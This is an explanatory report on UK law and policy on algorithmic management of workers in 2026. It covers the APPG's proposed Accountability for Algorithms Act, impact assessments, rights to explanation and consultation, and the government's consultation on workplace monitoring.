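The same Act expanded the ICO's enforcement powers and, from 19 June 2026, created a formal process for data protection complaints, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. Its changes to the right of access were more limited. Tan (2026) says in *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* that the Act wrote long-standing ICO guidance on employees' requests into statute.

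The Employment Rights Act 2025 deals with some of the conditions Gilbert described but does not regulate the software. Clear Insurance Management's *2026 employment update* lists a consultation under the Act on guaranteed hours, reasonable notice of shifts and compensation for cancelled ones. These rights could help a woman rearranging childcare at the last minute, whether a manager or a program changed her rota. Osborne Clarke's *Workplace surveillance technologies* also refers to the "removal" of the two-year wait for protection from unfair dismissal, though other accounts describe a cut to six months.

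The Act appears to contain no duty to consult workers about technology, although Labour had promised one. The TUC's consultation response, *Make Work Pay*, quotes the party's pledge that employers' plans for surveillance technology would be subject to "consultation and negotiation" with unions or elected staff representatives. The UK government now says that such a duty would need new primary legislation, and that it may decide not to intervene. Littler's *UK government consults workplace monitoring technologies* calls the July 2026 consultation the first significant step towards meeting the commitment. The consultation closed on 30 September, and on 3 December *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools* (Hodge, 2026) still presented the matter as undecided.

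Since 2021, the main gaps have changed as follows:

| Gap in 2021 | Position in late 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on fully automated decisions | Employers may make more of them, with safeguards | Wider |
| Seeing how a system works | Access rights remain, but the new safeguards apply only where no human is meaningfully involved | Much the same |
| Checking for discrimination before use | Still no general duty on private employers | Unchanged |
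| Consulting workers on technology | Only the older, limited duties apply | Unchanged |
| Notice of shifts | New rights, with the details under consultation | Narrowing |
| Protection from unfair dismissal | Shorter wait or none for employees, but other workers remain outside | Narrowing for employees |
| Enforcement of data protection | More powers for the ICO and a new complaints process | Narrower on paper |

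## The proposed rights to assessment, explanation and consultation

The APPG on the Future of Work, working with IFOW, designed the Accountability for Algorithms Act to close several of these gaps. Under its main duty, companies and public bodies planning to use an algorithmic system with significant effects on work or workers would first have to assess those effects, disclose the assessment and act on it. A separate schedule would give workers rights to a full explanation of such systems and to involvement in their design and use. The schedule would also cover flexible working, disconnecting outside agreed hours and reasonable notice of shifts.

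The Act would also cover partly automated systems, so Leah's employer could not avoid it by pointing to the supervisor's signature on her warning. "All workers" would have the right to involvement, presumably including the agency picker in the next aisle.

Gilbert's own publications contribute most on impact assessment. When the APPG says that every assessment must cover equality, it cites a 2020 study of AI in hiring that she co-wrote. It also draws on the study to point out that employers can easily import software that nobody has checked against British law, which helps explain why the Act would place duties on suppliers as well as employers. But the APPG credits the four-part structure of its assessment to David Leslie's evidence, not Gilbert's.

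### Transparency, consultation and involvement

Transparency means telling workers that a system exists, what it is for and how it affects them. Consultation means asking workers for their views before the employer decides, and considering their answers. Involvement means workers help design the system or work out how the employer will use it.

An employer can offer any one of these without the others. Leah's employer could put up a clear notice about the target on the morning it takes effect, when it is too late to object. It could ask pickers what they think of "new productivity software" without mentioning that missed targets lead to warnings, so they could comment but wouldn't know what to object to. Or it could invite three pickers to help design the scanner's display, but tell them nothing about the scoring and never ask the other pickers anything.

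An employer can consult properly and still reject every objection. Collective bargaining differs because a union negotiates for the workforce and can refuse to agree. The UK government uses Acas definitions, under which consultation involves talking and listening, while negotiation aims at "a documented agreement".

| Process | What pickers can do about the target | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Learn how the software sets it and what happens if they miss it | The employer |
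| Consultation | Object before the employer adopts it | The employer |
| Involvement | Help to choose or test what the software measures | Usually the employer |
| Collective bargaining | Negotiate for a different target through a union | Both sides, though the employer may impose a target if talks fail |

The APPG blurs the distinction between two of these by describing involvement as an "enhanced form of consultation". It says involvement should be "reasonable" and start when an employer first considers a system, but doesn't say how many workers should take part or whether they could block anything. Without a clearer definition, an employer could claim to have met the duty by running one workshop.

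### Explanation and trade secrets

James Bloodworth told the APPG on the Future of Work that managers gave him productivity targets supposedly based on other people's speed. He and his colleagues had "no oversight of the algorithm itself" and could not tell whether anyone was meeting the targets. The right to an explanation would let workers find out which systems monitor them, allocate their work, set their pay or discipline them, and what each system measures. Employers would have to explain this in terms that people without technical knowledge could understand, and tell workers how to seek redress.

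Even MPs have struggled to get a consistent account of such a system. An Amazon representative, Brian Palmer, acknowledged to the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee that the company could dismiss an employee with three productivity flags. Amazon later wrote that his answer was not fully correct, and in March 2023 the committee complained of discrepancies in the company's evidence.

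Developers worry that a full explanation would expose their intellectual property and help workers game the system. The APPG proposed a layered approach, in which workers would learn a system's purpose, measures and effects, and regulators could ask for more sensitive details. This would work well for Leah. She needs to know that the target follows the site's average, that helping a colleague doesn't count and that three weeks below target leads to a warning, all of which can be explained without the source code.

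It would work less well for a hidden score that combines dozens of measures. The weight given to each measure may be commercially valuable, so the "full" explanation would probably be a summary, even though a worker would need to know the weights to challenge the result. The worry about gaming seems weaker. A picker who knows that only scans count might leave the heavy items to others, but pickers would soon work out what counts without being told.

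### The impact assessment in four parts

Under the APPG's proposal, the law would set the aim and basic requirements of an assessment, and regulators and industry bodies would decide the method. The assessment's four parts could apply to Leah's warehouse as follows.

Before buying the software, the employer would first identify who might be affected. This would most obviously include the pickers, especially those who are disabled, pregnant or new to the job, but also agency workers and the supervisors who would have to issue the warnings. The APPG wanted workers to take part in the rest of the assessment too.

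The second step is to analyse the risks, with the Good Work Charter as a possible checklist. Suppose the site has 200 pickers, and 20 of them have a health condition that slows them down. The employer runs the software on last month's scans without issuing any warnings. The employer finds that eight of those 20 pickers (40%) would have received a warning, compared with 18 of the other 180 (10%).

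To run the test, the employer would need to know which pickers have a health condition, and some may prefer not to say. At a site with only three disabled pickers, a single warning would raise their rate by 33 percentage points, so the percentages would mean little and the employer might learn more by talking to the pickers.

The employer would then have to act on the findings. It could lower the target for pickers who need it, count time spent helping colleagues, or require supervisors to speak to a picker before signing a warning. Some of these changes might need the supplier's help, and the APPG would make suppliers share the duty. But the duty is only to take "appropriate" action, and the group did not say how serious a risk must be to rule a system out.

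Finally, the employer would keep reassessing the system. If the site's average pushed the target up to 110 after six months, the original results would no longer describe the system in use, and the employer would have to repeat the comparison.

An employer could complete all four steps on paper and change nothing. To prevent this, the APPG proposed compulsory disclosure, some independent evaluation and enforcement by regulators. It did not say who would choose or pay the evaluator, and an evaluator who relied on the employer for future work would have a reason to be lenient. The duty to act is the best protection against empty paperwork, because an employer that found the 40% rate and ignored it would be breaking the law before Leah received her warning. Without that duty, the assessment would mostly be useful as evidence in a later claim.

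Cost is a more serious objection for small firms. The APPG's threshold depends on a system's effect on workers, not the employer's size, so a café that shares out shifts through an app might have to do an assessment. Martha Lane-Fox, a former president of the British Chambers of Commerce, told the Business and Trade Committee in July 2026 that she imagined a small business owner pleading, "don't make us do more stuff". She said the country should first make better use of the rules it has.

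Suppliers could reduce the burden by testing an app once and giving the results to every customer. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) supports this division of work, arguing that developers are too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems and that responsibility should lie with whoever is best able to prevent harm. But a supplier cannot know whether one café's manager uses the app to punish people who refuse late shifts, so the café would still need to do a short check of its own.

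### Unions and regulators

The APPG argued that individual rights were not enough, because software sorts people into groups and somebody has to compare results between groups. Unions and specialist charities could use the rights to explanation and involvement on behalf of members who gave permission. Unions would also have their own right to be consulted whenever an employer introduced a "high risk" tool. A union could then ask about the warning rate for all disabled pickers, not only Leah's record.

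The APPG wanted to expand the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum to enforce the Act. The forum brings together the regulators for data protection, competition and communications, and the equality regulator and a planned enforcement body for employment rights would join them. It could certify systems, impose conditions on their use or suspend them, and run supervised trials of new approaches. The power to suspend would help Leah most, because a regulator could stop the target while her employer corrected it. That power would also turn a body set up for cooperation into an enforcer, and the APPG accepted that Britain might eventually need a specialist AI regulator instead.

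### Consultation and the pace of adoption

The UK government wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and has warned that compulsory consultation could deter firms from using beneficial technology. It has also pointed out that employers often introduce software gradually, through pilots and updates. In Leah's warehouse, the scan rates might first appear on a manager's screen, then become a score and only later lead to warnings. It is hard to say when the employer should consult. One answer, which the government asked about in its own consultation, is to require employers to consult when they use the technology to assess performance or to decide on discipline, pay or dismissal.

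Supporters of consultation reply that it makes technology work better. In IFOW's survey, 49% of USDAW members thought more consultation would lead to better design and more effective use. The APPG supported this claim with Gilbert's evidence on productivity. However, the survey measured opinion and did not compare firms that consulted with firms that didn't.

The economist Carl-Benedikt Frey gave the Business and Trade Committee better evidence on productivity. He said that the firms that did best during the computer revolution tended to be decentralised, with junior staff able to make decisions. This supports giving workers room to experiment, but it does not show that a legal duty to consult would have the same effect. Anna Thomas told the same hearing that eight case studies for Innovate UK, a public funding agency, had found some good practice but no employer that involved workers systematically,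 so there is little evidence about what full involvement would achieve.

techUK, the trade association for technology companies, worries more about firms adopting too little technology than about them adopting it badly. In its evidence to the business committee, summarised in techUK's *Post-pandemic economic growth for UK labour markets*, it argued that employers cannot find enough people with digital skills, and that more of those skills would raise wages and growth. It asked the government to lower the cost of adopting AI, offer a tax credit for training and publish non-statutory guidance on employment status.

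None of techUK's requests would place new duties on employers that use AI, but it did not argue against impact assessments, and it agreed with the APPG that a single enforcement body was needed. Its approach could help a warehouse picker who wants to retrain for a better-paid job much more than one who stays under the same target.

In its submission to the Business and Trade Committee, the TUC called the routine exclusion of workers from decisions "a key barrier to meaningful adoption", because they know where a tool would help and where it would fail. It disputes the idea that workers slow adoption down. It wants the law to extend collective bargaining to new technology and to require workplace impact assessments and human oversight of high-risk decisions. Adam Cantwell-Corn of the TUC told the committee that legislation should set a minimum standard, because otherwise employers who treat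 staff well risk being undercut by those who don't.

Algorithmic pay shows why the TUC wants more than transparency. Its submission cites Oxford University research on Uber, which found that drivers' hourly income before costs fell from over £22 to just over £19 after the company introduced dynamic pricing in 2023. A driver might learn from a full explanation why his pay had fallen, but the explanation would not raise his pay. Bargaining might raise it if he had a union that Uber had to negotiate with.

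Cantwell-Corn put collective bargaining coverage at 13% in Britain's private sector, compared with 88% in Sweden. A right to bargain over technology would therefore at first miss most of the people the APPG's individual rights would cover. The two kinds of rights work better together, because a union needs to know how a system works before it can negotiate over it.

### The political response

Trade unions welcomed the APPG's proposals in November 2021. Computer Weekly's *New law needed to rein in AI-powered workplace surveillance* quotes Frances O'Grady, then the TUC's general secretary, praising the proposed rights to disconnect and to be given clear information about AI decisions. But in June 2021 a government taskforce had already advised ministers to scrap the requirement for human review of automated decisions.

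The proposals had their clearest success in Parliament in April 2023, when the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee called for a legal requirement on businesses to assess the effects of new workplace technology. According to the Institute for the Future of Work, the committee also wanted workers to have a right to be notified and consulted when technology would put them under surveillance or significantly change their work. The notice would have to explain in plain English what the technology was and how it would affect workers.

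The committee's recommendation was weaker than the APPG's plan. It called for an assessment "to understand the scope and consequences" of technology but did not include a duty to act on the results. The committee noted that several submissions, including one from IFOW, supported the Accountability for Algorithms Act, but it did not endorse the Act. IFOW's witness was Thomas, not Gilbert. Parliament has not created the duty.

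On 8 July 2026 the UK government opened a consultation on workplace monitoring with three options. The first is a statutory code of practice. If an employer unreasonably ignored the code, a tribunal could adjust a worker's compensation by up to 25%, but only if the worker had won another claim, such as one for discrimination. The second is a legal duty to consult and negotiate, which would still let the employer go ahead without agreement. The third is guidance with no legal force. None includes the APPG's proposed duty to assess a system's effects and act on the findings.

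Ministers appeared before the Business and Trade Committee the same afternoon. Justin Madders asked Kate Dearden, the employment rights minister, whether the government planned to legislate on unequal bargaining power where algorithms set pay. She replied that the consultation would build an evidence base. When he asked whether it covered pay, she said that pay was essential to good work but did not answer directly. She said that workers "have to be involved" in shaping technology, but ministers did not commit to making this a right.

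The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said that members would write their report over the summer. The committee appears not to have published a separate report on the workforce by early December. By then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, it published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. That report draws on the workforce inquiry's evidence and proposes a "digital rights framework", but deals mainly with the safety of the most advanced AI models. It lists ten gaps in regulation, including liability and redress but not algorithmic management.

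The Joint Committee on Human Rights raised concerns closer to the APPG's in September. It had heard of AI systems flagging workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and concluded that gaps in regulation would leave some people without redress. The government had two months to respond, but no reply has been found.

In late November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill (*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, Business Quarter, December 2026). That makes an economy-wide law like the APPG's unlikely soon. But ministers can issue a code of practice on workplace monitoring under existing trade union legislation.
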